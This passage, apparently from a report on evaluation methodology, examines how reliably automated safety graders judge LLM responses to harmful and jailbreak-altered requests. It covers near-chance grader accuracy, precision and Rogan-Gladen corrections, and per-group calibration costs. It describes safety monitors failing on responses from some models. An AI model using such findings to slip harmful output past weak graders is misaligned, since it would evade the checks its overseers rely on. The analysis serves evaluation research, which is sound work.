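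In the experiments, fitting standard methods to all the calibration data instead of a tenth of it reduced the typical error by only 4.3%. All the methods did poorly on BiGGen Bench, a dataset with a separate scoring guide for each task. A single conversion from LLM scores to human scores may be impossible when the same score means something different on each task.

### Why one calibration may not transfer

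*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four automatic safety graders on 6,642 human-labelled responses. The responses came from four open-weight models and were replies to 100 harmful requests, many of them altered to get around safety training. People rated each response from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the study counted ratings of 3 or more as harmful. The raters judged whether the model was trying to comply, so instructions that wouldn't work could still count as harmful.

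To compare the graders, the researchers selected 2,746 responses, half of them harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The graders were usually not much more accurate than that. For the same kind of request, one grader's accuracy was as low as 45% on responses from Llama-3.1-8B and as high as 58% on responses from a larger Gemma model. Responses from larger models were slightly easier to judge overall, but the effect of the request type depended on which model had answered. Accuracy also varied between harm categories and varied more between individual requests.

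A different threshold would not have fixed this. For each type of request to Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers calculated the probability that a grader called JailJudge would score a randomly chosen harmful response above a randomly chosen harmless one. It ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, where 0.5 is chance. Quantile matching keeps the order of the scores, so it couldn't have helped either.

The low accuracy does not apply to safety grading in general, because people labelled only responses that another automatic judge had already flagged, which leaves out the obvious refusals. By the paper's counts, 1,437 of the labelled responses, or 22%, were actually harmful (its text swaps the two percentages). The four graders were specialized systems from 2024, so the results are little evidence about current general-purpose models. Human error probably does not explain the low scores, because a check of 90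 assignments found 95% agreement on whether a response was harmful. The variation in accuracy between models and requests is therefore better established than its overall level.

The study corrects reported rates of harm by multiplying them by the grader's precision, the share of flagged responses that are truly harmful. This removes false alarms but doesn't add the harmful responses the grader missed. In the running example, precision is 170/250, or 68%, so the corrected rate is 17%, below the true rate of 20%. Precision also depends on how common harm is, and falls to 31% when 5% of responses are harmful.

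The Rogan–Gladen correction handles a change in the share of harmful responses, but not a change in the grader's error rates. Suppose an evaluator knows the grader's true error rates for one model, then tests another whose style causes more false alarms, lowering specificity from 0.90 to 0.80. If 20% of the new model's responses are harmful, the grader flags 33%, and the correction using the first model's error rates gives an estimate of 31%. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest estimating separate error rates for groups such as short and long responses.

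Overall agreement can hide such differences. In the translation test by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, the grader Command-A also judged whether the regulated-advice answers were refusals, and its verdicts matched across languages 99.9% of the time. But almost none of the answers were refusals, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.00. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On violence and other overt harms, the verdicts matched 96% of the time, but alpha was 0.91. The 99.9% match is therefore almost no evidence about whether the grader would recognize a refusal to give regulated advice.

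Calibrating the grader separately for each model and harm category requires many labels. With 100 harmless responses for one model and one category, a specificity of 0.90 has a standard error of 3 points, which adds about 3.2 points of uncertainty to the corrected share. Four models and six categories would require 2,400 such labels, plus harmful examples for estimating sensitivity. A hierarchical model like the one in *Skewed Score* can reduce the number of labels needed by sharing information between groups. But it pulls estimates for groups with few labels toward the average, so evaluators could miss a model or category on which the grader does unusually badly.
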